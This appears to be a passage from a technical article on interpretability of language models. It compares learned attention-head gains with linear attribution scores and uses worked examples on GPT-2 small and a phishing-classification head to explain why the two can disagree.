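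Accuracy can also miss large effects. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) removed a group of heads from OLMoE, an open model, and tested it on the missing-name task. The average margin fell from 3.95 to 0.95, while accuracy stayed the same. In Huang's copying task, GPT-2 small was nearly always right, although its average log-probability for the right word was −0.83, equivalent to a probability of 44%.

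Recording the margin on every prompt at the same three gains would avoid these problems. If the margin on each prompt changes by equal and opposite amounts, the asymmetry comes from counting right answers. If the margins fall by more than they rise, the asymmetry comes from the model.

### Why learned gains differ from projections

Oikarinen and colleagues didn't compare their gains with attribution scores. The training loss shows why the two could disagree. With two labels, the loss on a prompt is log(1 + e^(−m)). Its slope with respect to β_h, starting from the unmodified model, is

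slope of loss = −(1 − p) T_h

where p is the probability of the right label and T_h is the margin's total slope, which includes the response of later layers. Training therefore begins by amplifying heads with a large average of (1 − p)T_h, whereas projections recommend heads with a large average of a_h.

The factor 1 − p gives more weight to prompts that the model gets wrong. Gema and colleagues derive the same factor for their projection scores and conclude that removing a head should raise the loss in proportion to its score. The increase is proportional to the score for small changes on one prompt, but not across prompts with different values of p.

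Head L14H11 received a large positive gain only on the phishing dataset, where the model labels web addresses "Phishing" or "Legitimate". It attends only to the word "Phishing" in the prompt, whatever the right label is. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that it specializes in detecting phishing, but it might just correct a bias towards "Legitimate".

Suppose the head adds 0.5 logits to "Phishing" on every address. Its score for the right label is then +0.5 on phishing addresses and −0.5 on legitimate ones. Averaged over equal numbers of both, its score is zero, so a projection would recommend leaving it alone. Now suppose the right label's margin is −0.3 on every phishing address and 1.5 on every legitimate one. With no later response to the head, the average of (1 − p)T_h is

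½ (0.574 × 0.5 − 0.182 × 0.5) ≈ 0.098

so training amplifies the head. Doubling it changes the margins to 0.2 and 1.0, and accuracy rises from 50% to 100%. Nothing in this example requires the head to distinguish phishing addresses from legitimate ones.

Multiplying a head's output by a gain is equivalent to scaling its output matrix, so the model's original training could already have made this adjustment. At a minimum of the training loss, the average slope of the loss with respect to every head's gain would be zero, regardless of the head's attribution scores. A head can therefore write strongly towards right answers and already have the best possible gain for typical text. Gains learned on a new task mostly reflect how that task differs from typical text.

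### Sweeping the gain and plotting the margin

To test the linear prediction directly, one would compute a head's attribution score on a prompt, vary β in small steps, record the margin at each step, and compare the margin's slope at β = 0 with the score.

The head in the worked example has a score of 1 and a margin of 3, and its output feeds only into the final normalization. The margins would be as follows.

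| β | −1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted margin | 2 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Actual margin | 2.29 | 2.73 | 2.96 | 3 | 3.04 | 3.14 | 3.20 |

The slope between the two points nearest zero is 0.40, well below the score. Someone who only removed the head would measure an effect of 0.71 and overestimate the score's accuracy.

For a head with layers after it, repeating the sweep with different parts of the model frozen gives more information. With all later layers and the final scale frozen, the margin must follow a straight line with slope a_h, so this run tests the code. Letting only the final scale change shows the effect of normalization. Letting everything change gives the total effect, whose slope at zero should match the one from backpropagation. The score covers only the head's output at the last position, so the matching sweep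 applies the gain only there. Applying the gain at every position also includes the head's effect through earlier positions.

How far to go in each direction depends on the purpose. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (2026) bounds the error of estimating the effect of removing part of a head's output from its gradient. If the gradient changes by at most L per unit of gain, the error is at most L/2 times the length of the removed part. The same argument for a gain of 1 + β gives

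error ≤ (L/2) β² |o_h|

so the bound for a gain of −1 is four times the bound for removal, and for a gain of 5 it is sixteen times as large. Small values of β therefore give the most reliable slope, while larger ones show where the prediction breaks down. The bound is only useful if L is known, and a sharp threshold in a later layer can make L very large.

Experiments that combine all these steps are rare. Floro and Benedetto measured log-odds in their sweep, but they scaled only part of each head's output and didn't compare the slope with a projection. Ahmad and colleagues tested linearity on GPT-2 small, but they measured how other heads responded to two name movers, not how the margin responded. Their fitted lines predicted 38 of 40 held-out averages to within two standard errors, and both misses were for L10H7.

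A fair test would also include heads with scores near zero, since a sweep of only the top-scoring heads can't reveal the ones that projections miss. It should keep a separate curve for each prompt, since an average can hide thresholds. For GPT-2 small, testing eight gains on each of the 144 heads takes 1,152 runs per prompt, which is modest for a model of that size.
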